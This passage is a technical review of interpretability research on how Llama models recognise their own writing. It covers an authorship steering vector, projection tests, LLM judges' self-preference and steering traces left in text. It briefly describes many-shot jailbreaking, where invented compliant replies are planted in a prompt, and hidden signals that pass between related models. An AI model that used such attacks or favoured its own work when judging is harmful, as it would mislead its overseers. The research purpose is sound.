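Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the texts that activated the vector most. The texts at the positive end were cheerful and conversational. One offered advice on regaining control of your personal life, and another praised people for donating socks. The negative end had angry forum posts, but also a technical passage about computing infrastructure and a description of how to light a plaque. The researchers point out that the positive end resembles what post-training encourages a chat model to write, and the negative end what it discourages.

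The passage about the plaque uses "I" repeatedly and still scored low, so first-person words aren't enough to activate the vector. Another low-scoring text was about the "self-reference effect" in psychology, so self-reference as a topic isn't enough either. It is harder to rule out that the vector represents general pleasantness. When Ackerman and Panickssery added too much of the vector, the model's output broke down into repetitions of the word "good", and they suggest that this word is part of what the vector represents.

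A comparison with other work suggests that the vector is not just a general direction for AI text. *SV-Detect* (2026) reports directions that separate human from AI text in several language models. When decoded into tokens, the AI end tends towards polished, formal and abstract language, and the human end towards casual language. In Llama, by contrast, conversational texts were at the "self" end and formal technical prose was at the other. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different texts, and *SV-Detect* averaged over the tokens of each text rather than taking its directions from the point where a model answers a question.

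Each layer has its own version of the vector, and activations at a text's tokens match their layer's version best in layers 4 to 6. The match is stronger for Llama's own texts, even when the model isn't asked who wrote them. The base model shows the same pattern, so this early difference between Llama's own texts and others doesn't depend on post-training. However, the base model couldn't use the difference to recognise its own writing.

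Around layer 16, the chat model shows a second peak at the end of the prompt. Between layers 14 and 16, the vector's activation at the last token starts to correlate strongly with the model's claims, and the correlation stays high in later layers. This second pattern doesn't appear in the base model, or in the chat model when the prompt lacks the tags that mark whose turn it is. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the early layers pick up features of the text and that the middle layers of the chat model turn them into a decision.

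The evidence supports this account, but part of it follows from the method. They built the vector from activations just before correct answers, so it was likely to track the answers at that position. The results at the text tokens are more informative, because the layer-16 vector came from a different place in the prompt. Averaged over all layers and text tokens, its activation was slightly higher for the model's own texts than for human ones, in both the base and the chat model. In the chat model only, it was also related to how much probability the model gave the correct answer:

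| Texts | Correlation for own texts | Correlation for human texts |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (continuations) | 0.108 | −0.125 |
| QA (answers to Quora questions) | 0.154 | −0.141 |

The opposite signs are consistent because the correct answer is to claim the model's own texts and deny human ones. In both cases, higher activation went with more willingness to claim the text. (A text conversion of Ackerman and Panickssery's preprint drops the words between the two QA figures, so −0.141 appears to belong to the model's own texts. The version published at the ICLR conference gives 0.154 for those.) All four correlations are statistically significant but weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the model's probabilities. The model's answer on a particular text must therefore depend mostly on something other than this average, such as activity at a few important tokens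 or along other directions.

### One direction or several

Ackerman and Panickssery extracted the final vector from all four collections together. To check whether it depended on any one of them, they repeated the extraction on each collection separately. They compared the resulting vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| | XSUM | DOLLY | SAD |
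|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| XSUM | | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| DOLLY | | | 0.49 |

The vectors from the three summary collections are about 26 to 32 degrees apart. The vector from the continuations is about 60 degrees from each of them. That is still much closer than chance, because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular.

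Whether this counts as one direction depends on the use. A cosine of 0.5 may well be enough for steering, since adding either vector also pushes the model some way along the other. It is much less satisfactory for removal, because projecting the CNN vector out of the SAD vector shortens the SAD vector only from 1 to $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$. Most of the average difference between Llama's continuations and human ones would remain, and a new probe could use it.

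Noise could explain some of the disagreement. The 290 pairs came from four collections, so each separate vector rests on fewer examples, and noisy estimates of the same direction won't match perfectly. But the summary vectors agree well anyway, so unless the continuations contributed far fewer pairs, they probably differ for a real reason. Splitting the continuations in half and extracting a vector from each half would test this. If those two vectors agreed with each other much better than with the summary vectors, noise couldn't be the main explanation.

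One plausible interpretation is that the vectors all represent a judgment about authorship but differ in the evidence they represent for it. The possible answers were of the same kind for every collection, but the features that reveal who wrote a one-sentence news summary are unlikely to be the ones that reveal who wrote a long forum post. Ackerman and Panickssery also think the shared part concerns self-recognition. They averaged the summary and continuation vectors, and the Tuned Lens decoded the average into many tokens about self and other. Averaging emphasises what the vectors have in common, so this result doesn't show what the rest of the continuation vector represents. Laubrock found that a probe trained on news ranked chat messages the wrong way round, which is another reason to expect evidence about authorship to vary by genre.

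### Related directions and replication

An authorship vector might also overlap with directions for other ways a model refers to itself. Two papers from 2026 describe such directions, both computed from differences between average activations.

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, started from the word "glint". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced ten texts in which it examined its own processing and reported any "glints" of recognition, and ten in which it described light glinting off a lake. Dadfar recorded the last-layer activation wherever the word appeared, averaged the activations within each context, and subtracted one average from the other. Activations from the same context had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 between contexts.

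The resulting direction separated 20 new prompts about the model's own processing from 20 on other subjects, with one exception. That prompt was about the design of computer processors, and Dadfar attributes its high score to frequent use of the word "processing". The direction may therefore reflect a topic as well as self-examination. When Dadfar added it to the model, it had the largest effect on introspective vocabulary at layer 2 of 32, well before the layer where the authorship vector works best. However, the direction came from the last layer, and it may not have the same meaning at such a different depth.

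The second direction concerns disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight chat models with and without their chat template, the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When asked about themselves, the models disclaimed inner experience or abilities in 53% of answers with the template and 36% without it. Removing the template raised the rate of statements such as "I feel" from 1% to 15%.

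Maczan extracted a disclaimer direction from three of the models by subtracting the average middle-layer activation without a disclaimer from the average with one. Adding this direction to a model without its template restored disclaimers to at least the level seen with the template. A random direction of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's rate of disclaimers by 25 percentage points, so the result for Qwen is less secure. Maczan also extracted a direction for statements of feeling, whose cosine with the disclaimer direction was between 0.17 and 0.44. The cosine would have been negative if disclaimers and statements of feeling were opposite ends of a single scale.

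The disclaimer direction seems the more likely of the two to overlap with the authorship vector. In Llama-3.1-8B it comes from layer 15, close to the authorship vector's layer 16, and both directions depend on the format of the conversation. A habit of disclaiming can also lower a model's claim rate, as it may have done for GPT-5. If the directions overlap, removing the authorship vector would also change how the model describes itself in other contexts.

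Nobody appears to have measured this overlap. Dadfar compared the "glint" direction with random directions and with one that controls refusals of harmful requests, and found that the refusal direction was almost at right angles to it. Maczan compared the disclaimer direction with the one for statements of feeling. A fair test would extract all these directions from the same model, at the same layer and position, because the coordinates of different models don't necessarily correspond.

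The authorship vector also appears to have no published replication in another open model. Ackerman and Panickssery expect their findings to extend to larger models and other families, but when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they examined only its answers. The classifiers in *LLM Self-Recognition* make it plausible that similar directions exist elsewhere, but don't show that any of them controls what a model claims.

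The closest follow-up is G.'s work on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which found a different direction. G. grouped activations by the entropy of the model's next prediction, meaning how widely it spread its probability over possible tokens, and took the main direction along which the groups varied. The extraction did not use the texts' authorship, but adding this direction changed which texts the model claimed to have written. No single probe G. tried correlated much above 0.6 with the model's authorship claims. G. suggests that several partly redundant signals contribute to recognition in the larger model, and that a single direction captures only some of them.

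## Adding the direction to change what the model claims

Ackerman and Panickssery tested their vector by adding it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations while the model answered questions about authorship. With suitable settings, they could make the model say it had written every text or none of them, regardless of who wrote them. They could also change its answer by adding the vector only to its activations on the text being read, which is more informative about how the model perceives a text. Neither result shows that the model relies on this direction without steering.

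### Layer, multiplier and position

Steering a model means choosing a layer, a multiplier and a set of token positions. The layer determines how much of the network still runs after the edit. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The authorship vector has length one, so a multiplier of 4 moves an activation by 4. The positions determine whether the edit affects the text, the question or the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The first experiments steered at the end of the prompt. They added the vector to push the model towards claiming a text (positive steering) and subtracted it to push the model towards denying having written the text (negative steering).

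Multipliers of 3 to 6 at layers 14 to 16 worked best. With these settings, positive steering made the model claim authorship in essentially 100% of cases, and negative steering made it deny authorship just as reliably. Without steering, the model claimed authorship of about 35% of the texts it hadn't written. The pattern was the same on two new sets of texts, one of them made up of answers to Quora questions. Steering in the early layers did little or backfired. Steering became effective quite suddenly at layer 14, peaked at layer 16 and quickly lost its effect in later layers.

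The late drop fits Ackerman and Panickssery's account of the middle layers. They suspect the model has reached its verdict by layer 16 and then combines it with the list of possible answers to choose a letter. Steering towards "me" after that point would come too late to change the letter.

Steering of this kind changes the claim rate and makes the answers useless for measuring sensitivity. If the model claims every text, its own or not, its answers contain no information about authorship, and d′ can't be calculated. The evidence of authorship is still there, because the edit doesn't reach the text's tokens.

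### Why a stronger push can work less well

At layer 16, a multiplier of 10 made the model claim about 80% of other authors' texts as its own, fewer than a multiplier of 4 did. Even higher multipliers made the model produce nonsense.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified language model that has no attention. It gives each context a vector and converts this vector directly into next-token probabilities. The steering vector is the average for contexts that express some concept minus the average for contexts that don't. In this model, adding $\alpha$ times the steering vector multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

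$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

Here $M(z)$ measures how strongly the token is associated with the concept. It is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it.

Suppose a model chooses between three tokens: "Someone" with $M = -1$, "Me" with $M = 1$, and "good" with $M = 2$. Their starting probabilities are 70%, 29% and 1%.

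| Multiplier | "Someone" | "Me" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| 6 | 0% | 7% | 93% |

A moderate push moves probability from "Someone" to "Me", as intended. With a stronger push, "good" becomes the most likely token because its factor grows fastest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the push gets stronger, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a single peak and then fall, while those of the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so a multiplier that suits one text may be too strong for another.

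Real transformers also rescale the last activation to a standard size before converting it into probabilities. If $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ is much larger than the rest of the activation, the rescaled activation depends almost only on the direction of $\mathbf{v}$, so the output hardly depends on the prompt. This is probably why Llama, under very strong steering, answered unrelated questions by repeating "good". Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models and mostly found the expected patterns.

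Training brings a model's prediction error close to a minimum, so even weak steering in either direction increases it, roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Halving a small multiplier should therefore cut the increase to about a quarter. This is a reason to use the weakest steering that works, which for Llama's authorship vector would be a multiplier of about 3. This applies to average error on ordinary text, so steering can still improve a particular behaviour.

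### What else the vector changes

The vector might make the model more agreeable in general, rather than affecting authorship claims specifically. To test this, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model during an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognising people's names. At layer 16, positive steering had no effect, and negative steering had a modest effect when the multiplier was high enough. Steering also had scattered effects at a few earlier layers. A second unrelated task gave similar results.

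Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the negative end of the vector represents "not self" and so has something in common with other kinds of negation. That seems plausible. If so, negative steering provides weaker evidence than positive steering, because when it makes the model deny writing a text, part of the effect may be a general tendency to say no.

The vector's leftover bias toward the letter A becomes a bias toward B under negative steering. When the researchers asked for the Roman numeral for one, the negatively steered model answered B whichever answer was correct. It did so even when B was listed before A, so the bias is toward the letter, not its position. Negative steering also made the model deny being Llama, but "I am" was answer A in that question, as it was in the Optimus Prime question, so the bias toward B could explain the denial.

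Answers given in words are more convincing than answers given as letters. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model a news passage about election lawsuits and asked who had written it, the unsteered model suggested a journalist. With positive steering, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Steering also changed its answer when it had to choose between "Mine" and "Someone else's". When asked for an example of an AI assistant, the steered model described one called Samantha, who was there to assist "me (a human)". The vector therefore seems to affect how the model talks about itself more generally, though these are single examples.

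The model also produced made-up reasons for its steered verdicts. One test passage contained the words "I'm a large language model", and without steering the model classified the passage as probably its own. With negative steering, it attributed the passage to someone else, possibly a journalist, and gave as its reason that the tone was too formal and investigative to be its own. A model's explanation of an authorship judgement is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the judgement.

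Besides trying the vector on other tasks, it would be useful to try a random vector of the same length on the original task. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), which studies whether models answer from the prompt or from what they learned in training, makes this comparison for its own steering vector. If a random vector also made Llama claim texts, the effect would come from disturbing the model and not from this particular direction. This seems unlikely, since adding and subtracting the authorship vector had opposite effects. But a random direction did substantially lower Qwen's rate of disclaimers in Maczan's experiments, so the control is worth running.

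### Colouring the text

To test whether the vector affects the model's perception of a text, which steering the answer can't show, Ackerman and Panickssery added the layer-16 vector to every token of the text but not to the answer position. They call this "colouring" the text. They added the vector at every layer, so the additions can build up in the residual stream. When the model judged one text at a time, positive colouring made it more likely to claim the text, and negative colouring made it less likely.

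This result has a simple explanation that doesn't involve perception. Attention could copy the added vector from the text to the answer position, where it would have the same effect as ordinary steering.

The paired task makes this explanation much less likely. The model sees two texts and answers "1" or "2", and neither number is a claim of authorship in itself. If attention only carried a general signal for "me" to the answer position, the signal would be the same whichever text it came from and couldn't favour the right number. Yet Ackerman and Panickssery could make the model switch its choice by colouring one of the texts with the vector, so the model must have kept track of which text had it. A tendency to agree, or to say "I", wouldn't produce this result either.

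The experiment doesn't establish what the model detects in a coloured text. The vector partly represents pleasantness, and Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to pick their own text tend to pick the one they consider best, so colouring might work by making a text seem better. Researchers could check this by colouring the same texts and asking the model which is better written. If colouring changed that answer just as much, the experiment would be weaker evidence about authorship than it seems.

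Colouring also doesn't work with every direction that changes the model's claims. G. found that adding an entropy direction only to a summary's tokens never made Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claim a human's summary as its own.

Ackerman and Panickssery suggest, without testing it, that colouring could help defend models against many-shot jailbreaking. In this attack, a user fills the prompt with invented earlier replies in which the model complies with harmful requests. Subtracting the vector from the user's text and adding it to the model's own output might stop the model from accepting the invented replies as its own.

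### Why control doesn't prove use

Steering can mislead us about how the model normally judges authorship. Adding a large enough multiple of the direction may change the answer through a mechanism that plays little part in ordinary judgements.

Suppose the model bases its verdict on a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and claims a text when the component along $\mathbf{u}$ is above zero. For ordinary texts, this component lies between −1 and 1. The researchers have found a different direction, $\mathbf{v}$, whose cosine with $\mathbf{u}$ is 0.5. Adding $4\mathbf{v}$ raises the component along $\mathbf{u}$ by 2, so the model claims every text. Subtracting $4\mathbf{v}$ makes it deny every text. Steering with $\mathbf{v}$ works perfectly both ways, although the model ignores the part of $\mathbf{v}$ that is at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$.

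The steering results would be easier to interpret if we knew how large the push is compared with ordinary variation in activations. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* leaves its steering vector at its original length, so a multiplier of 1 moves an activation by the average difference between the two groups of prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery scaled their vector to length one, which removes this reference point. If Llama's own texts and human texts typically differed by 1 along the vector, a multiplier of 4 would push activations far beyond their normal range.

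The vector's activation at the last token correlates strongly with the model's claims from about layer 16 onwards, which is further evidence that the model may use the vector. But the correlation could also arise if the vector only reflected a decision made elsewhere in the model. Ackerman and Panickssery recognised that steering couldn't settle the question, so they also tested what happens when the vector's component is removed.

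### Steering judges away from their own texts

The same technique might reduce a judge's preference for its own work. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Breaking the Mirror*. Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then judged which summary of each article was better. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where its choice depended on the order. In one version of the task, labels identified Llama's own summary, while in the other the prompt didn't mention authorship.

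A judge that prefers its own summary may be right, so the researchers needed an independent verdict. They took the majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sorted Llama's choices into three groups:

- unjustified self-preference, where Llama chose its own summary and the other judges preferred GPT-3.5's
- justified self-preference, where Llama chose its own summary and the other judges agreed
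- unbiased agreement, where Llama and the other judges all preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

A good intervention would reverse the choices in the first group and leave the other two alone.

Barzdukas and colleagues made steering vectors in two ways. The first was contrastive activation addition, which subtracts the average activation on biased choices from the average on unbiased ones. The second used optimisation. They kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted an added vector $\mathbf{s}$ by gradient descent to minimise

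$$-\log P(Y_+ \mid X; \mathbf{s}) - \log\big(1 - P(Y_- \mid X; \mathbf{s})\big),$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y_+$ is the answer that chooses GPT-3.5's summary and $Y_-$ is the original biased answer. This method needed far fewer examples.

They compared the vectors with two simpler approaches. One was a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model's parameters to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. Here, the preferred answers were those the other judges had chosen. The table shows the share of choices each method reversed, with steering at a multiplier of 0.1.

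| Method | Unjustified self-preference (higher is better) | Justified self-preference (lower is better) | Unbiased agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

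Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, about twice as many as DPO. Barzdukas and colleagues present this as a substantial improvement, but the other columns suggest it isn't, because the vectors also spoiled many right choices. With 100 choices of each kind, the averaged vector for hidden authors would correct 97 wrong choices and spoil 110 right ones, the optimised one would correct 97 and spoil 97, and DPO would correct 49 and spoil 19. In practice the balance depends on how common each kind of choice is. DPO may also have an unfair advantage, because its training data seem to have included all the examples.

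(The figures for the warning are hard to believe. Taken literally, it reversed every justified choice and no unjustified ones. The last two numbers in that row may be the shares of choices that stayed the same.)

Barzdukas and colleagues take the damage to correct choices as a sign that self-preference involves several directions, or that the model represents it non-linearly. Either could be true, but the results for the averaged vectors have a simpler explanation. These vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's choices of its own summary, justified or not, and left most of its choices of GPT-3.5's summary unchanged. A single direction that made Llama choose the other model's summary would have much the same effect. Llama would favour itself less often but judge quality no better, just as steering along the authorship vector changes the claim rate without improving recognition. This explanation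 fits the optimised vectors less well, since they also reversed at least half of the choices in the last column. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a remaining bias towards one position in the pair may have affected their results, and they recommend testing one text at a time.

It is also doubtful how much of the "unjustified" preference was bias. People who checked 283 of the other judges' decisions agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% in the unjustified group. In more than half of those cases, they didn't support the verdict that made Llama's choice count as biased.

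In later work by several of the same researchers, Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its own inferior answers to open-ended instructions an average vote probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On reading-comprehension questions, it gave its own inferior answers 33.5%, 7.6 points less than it gave other models'. Most of these mistaken votes would apparently have happened whoever had written the answer. *Breaking the Mirror* has no such comparison, so its vectors may have been correcting ordinary errors of judgement as well as any preference for Llama's own work.

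### Traces that steering leaves in text

Steering also leaves traces in what a model writes, and another copy of the model can detect them. *LLM Self-Recognition* added a different random vector to each of two copies of a model while they wrote. The vectors had no intended meaning, and 99.7% of their entries were zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 12 of the 4,096 entries were nonzero. An unsteered copy then read the texts, and a small neural network learned to predict from that copy's activations which vector had been added.

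The paper reports accuracy above 98% in several settings. For texts of up to 512 tokens, accuracy was at least 99% for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and between 84% and 96% for two smaller Llama models. The researchers could also identify the vector without training a classifier, by checking which of the two vectors each token's activation was closer to and taking a majority vote. This method was right for 84.6% of texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

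The formula for steering strength suggests that such a trace could build up from small changes in word choice. Adding a vector makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and these preferences, almost undetectable in one word, add up over hundreds. Consistent with this, the classifier was close to chance on the first tokens of a text and improved later on. Exact wording can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 89.3% after another program had heavily paraphrased the texts. The steering also did little visible damage, lowering scores on a broad test of knowledge by at most 2% in relative terms for the Llama models and about 6% for Ministral.

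The trace depends on the kind of model. A classifier built on Llama's activations did little better than chance at identifying the steering vector behind Ministral's texts. The paper compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on another model's text acquires a trait that the text never mentions, provided the two models are closely related. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model on text from a steered one shifts the new model's activations in the direction of the steering vector, at the same layers where the steering took place. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that a search over possible prompts can sometimes put the hidden trait into words, such as the name of an animal that steering made the model that wrote the text favour.

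Models also leave traces in their text without steering. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, a linear classifier detected these traces in news summaries of one or two sentences. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUC of 0.99 without the article as input. Removing capital letters and punctuation and keeping only pairs of nearly equal length changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

"Self-recognition" is too strong a term for part of this result. The classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries was 98.0% accurate on that model's own texts and 98.7% accurate on Ministral's, so it had mostly learned to recognise AI writing in general. Ministral's classifier was more specific, as its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's texts to between 77% and 81% on those of the Llama models.

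The random vectors are the more worrying result for anyone who wants to erase authorship information, because they show that text can carry information about its writer's internal state along directions unrelated to the concept of "me". Removing the authorship vector from a reader's activations would leave the text unchanged, so the reader could still encode that information along other directions. However, the experiments detected these traces with classifiers and direct comparisons, not by asking the reading model who wrote the text, so it is still unknown whether a model can use them in its own answers.

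## Projecting the direction out

Steering showed that Ackerman and Panickssery's vector can control what Llama-3-8B-Instruct claims, but not that the model normally uses it. To test whether it does, they removed the vector's component from the model's activations while the model judged texts. If the model relies on this direction, removing it should change the model's answers about authorship but not its answers to unrelated questions.

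### How the edit works and where it applies

The edit happens during a forward pass, the single run through all the layers that produces one token. After the chosen layer, the program replaces the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the chosen position with $\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h})\mathbf{v}$ and passes the result to the next layer. This sets the component along $\mathbf{v}$ to zero for every text, whereas steering shifts every text by the same amount.

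An edit at the answer position removes the information the direction carries there, but leaves the activations at the text's own tokens unchanged. As *Represented but misread* explains, the last position can attend directly to the text at every layer, and can also get information about it through the question's tokens. Later layers could therefore collect the same evidence from the text again.

An edit at the text positions acts on the evidence itself but removes only the part along this direction. It can also come too late, because later tokens may already have copied the evidence by the middle layers. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* found something similar for the signal that marks a message as the assistant's turn. The Qwen and gpt-oss models where the researchers traced this signal relied mostly on the message's closing tokens and picked it up in the first two-thirds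 of the network. If Llama collects evidence of authorship in a similar way, some of it may be on the tokens between the text and the answer, which neither of Ackerman and Panickssery's edits covered.

Other researchers project a direction out everywhere instead of choosing where to do it. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which studies how models represent factual truth, does this at every layer and token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of its model, because later layers could write the component back after an edit at a single layer. Removing a direction everywhere is more thorough, but it reveals less about where the model uses that direction.

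### The effect on the model's claims

Ackerman and Panickssery first projected the vector out at the answer position in layer 16. On three sets of texts, the model's rate of claiming authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, "irrespective of true authorship". Elsewhere, they describe this as a decrease of 50–60%, which is consistent if the decrease is relative, since 50% would then fall to 20–25%.

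Projecting the vector out had no effect on the unrelated control tasks, so it is unlikely that the vector matters only because it makes the model agree or choose a particular letter. Negative steering was less specific. With the vector projected out, the model still said it was Llama and chose the right Roman numeral, but it got both wrong under negative steering.

The edit didn't change the base model's answers either. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the base model, which scores at chance, relies on something other than knowledge of its own style. It had no recognition to lose, but its claim rate could still have fallen. The unchanged rate counts against the idea that removing the vector makes every Llama model answer "no".

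Projecting the vector out after layer 16 had no effect. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's view that the model's answer is already determined by then. The result also makes it less likely that the remaining claims arose because later layers restored the component and used it to claim texts. If they had, one would expect them to use it in the unedited model too, so removing it after layer 16 should have had an effect.

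The experiment would be stronger with a control that projected out other directions on the same authorship task. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes such a control. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but preserved the behaviour under study. This control is fairly easy to pass because a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically carries only about 1/64 of an activation's length. Removing it therefore changes the activation much less than removing a direction with a large component. In his steering experiments, Laubrock used a harder control, drawing random directions from the 20 dimensions along which activations varied most. This method would also suit a projection test.

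### Fewer claims can mean the same recognition

The figures that Ackerman and Panickssery give for this experiment don't separate claims about the model's own texts from claims about human ones. The overall fall is therefore compatible with very different effects on recognition. The table uses invented numbers for a model that judges equal numbers of its own and human texts. The last column gives the criterion, a measure of reluctance to claim a text:

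$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

| Invented example | Claims own texts | Claims human texts | Average claim rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0.77 | 0 |
| After, recognition unchanged | 40% | 15% | 27.5% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| After, recognition halved | 34% | 21% | 27.5% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| After, recognition gone | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0 | 0.60 |

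All three outcomes have the same average claim rate, so a fall from about 50% to under 30% is consistent with any of them. In the second row, the model claims far fewer texts but separates the two authors as well as before. The higher threshold, not weaker evidence, lowers its accuracy from 65% to 62.5% and narrows the gap between its two claim rates from 30 to 25 percentage points.

This could happen because zero isn't necessarily a neutral value for the component along the direction. Suppose the model adds up its evidence for "mine" and claims a text when the total is above zero. The total averages 0.385 for its own texts and −0.385 for human ones, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the claim rates in the first row. Now suppose 0.65 of every total comes from the direction, whoever wrote the text. Projecting the direction out lowers every total by 0.65 and produces the second row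 almost exactly. In this example, many of the model's claims depend on the direction, even though it contains no information about who wrote the text.

Llama's vector is more informative than that, because its component at the answer position varies with the model's claims. But those claims are only loosely related to true authorship, so a component that tracks them closely could still carry little information about who wrote the text. Setting the component to its average over all texts, instead of to zero, would remove the differences between texts but keep any constant push towards claiming authorship. If d′ then fell, the direction would have been helping the model tell the authors apart.

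Experiments on another kind of decision confirm that a model's threshold can move while its sensitivity stays the same. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act when a situation calls for it, for example by calling a tool. They steered four models towards acting, then trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate the steered one. The copies became more likely to act on every outside benchmark the researchers scored. On the five benchmarks where they could compute the AUC, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The researchers had chosen steering strengths that kept sensitivity roughly constant, so the result doesn't show that thresholds usually move this way.

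One could tell which row of the table describes Llama if one had its separate claim rates for its own and human texts, before and after the projection, because these rates give both d′ and the criterion. Ackerman and Panickssery's threshold-independent accuracy measure from the individual tests would also be enough, but they don't report it after the projection.

Testing 250 texts of each kind would be enough to tell the rows apart. At that size, chance would typically move d′ by about 0.12 in this example, while the rows differ by 0.39. Llama's actual sensitivity is lower than in the example, so detecting a partial loss would take more texts.

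A denial can coexist with some recognition, as one of Ackerman and Panickssery's examples shows. Asked about a passage containing the words "I'm a large language model", the model with the vector projected out replied that it was "definitely not me", but in the same answer called it "a response from a large language model like myself". The passage makes it easy to infer that a language model wrote it, and one answer is weak evidence, but the model clearly hadn't lost all the relevant information.

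### Removing the direction from the text

Ackerman and Panickssery also projected the vector out of the text tokens, but not out of the answer position. They then counted how often this lowered the model's probability of giving the correct answer. If the edit had no systematic effect, the probability should fall in about half of the trials.

| Presentation | Texts | Trials in which the correct answer became less probable | p-value |
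|---|---|---|---|
| One text | SAD (continuations) | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| One text | QA (answers to Quora questions) | 58.1% | 0.0008 |
| Two texts | SAD | 52.9% | 0.12 |
| Two texts | QA | 55.9% | 0.002 |

Three of the four results are statistically significant, but all four are close to 50%. The counts also don't reflect the size of each change, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points counts as much as a drop of 30.

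Still, these results are better evidence about recognition than the fall in claims is. A general reluctance to claim texts would make the correct answer less probable for the model's own texts and more probable for human ones. With equal numbers of each, the count would stay at 50%. In the paired task, the model has to choose one of the two texts, so a reluctance to claim texts wouldn't favor either one. The edit must therefore have done more than lower the claim rate.

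The edit may only have made the model less confident, which is how Ackerman and Panickssery describe the result. If it moved every probability halfway towards 50%, the correct answer would become less probable whenever the model had been right and more probable whenever it had been wrong. For a model that is right 58% of the time, the correct answer would therefore become less probable in 58% of cases, about the highest figure in the table. The texts would still rank in the same order from least to most likely to be the model's own, so the AUC wouldn't change. The counts can't show whether the model also made more mistakes, but comparing its accuracy before and after the edit would.

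The small effect didn't surprise Ackerman and Panickssery. They write that "it is not realistic to suppose" that a vector made from a few hundred short texts could capture every signal about writing style. Their measurements of the text tokens support this. Averaged over layers and tokens, the vector's activation was only 0.0054 higher for the model's own texts than for human ones on the continuations, and 0.0061 higher on the Quora answers. Removing the vector can't eliminate much more of the difference between the two groups than the vector carries.

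The vector may also be a poor match for the evidence in the text, because it comes from the point where the model is about to answer. At the text tokens, it is most active in the upper half of the layers, while the layer-specific versions of the vector peak much earlier. A fairer attempt to remove the evidence would extract a separate direction for each layer from the text tokens.

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude from the projections that the chat model relies on the vector to judge authorship. This seems right for claiming a text, since claims fell by about half while the control tasks and the base model were unaffected. Whether the model could still tell its own texts from human ones is an open question. G. similarly describes the vector as a cause of the model's claims but the mechanism of identification as not established. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would be a better model for studying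 that mechanism, because it separated its own summaries from human ones so clearly in G.'s tests that a real loss of recognition would be easy to detect.

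## Erasing authorship information with LEACE

Ackerman and Panickssery removed a single direction that they had chosen in advance. LEACE instead takes a set of activations, each labelled with the author of the text, and computes the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the label. Researchers have used it on grammar, gender and medical images. No published work appears to have used it on a model's recognition of its own writing, so any claim about its effect on authorship is a prediction from theory and from these other cases.

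### When every linear classifier fails

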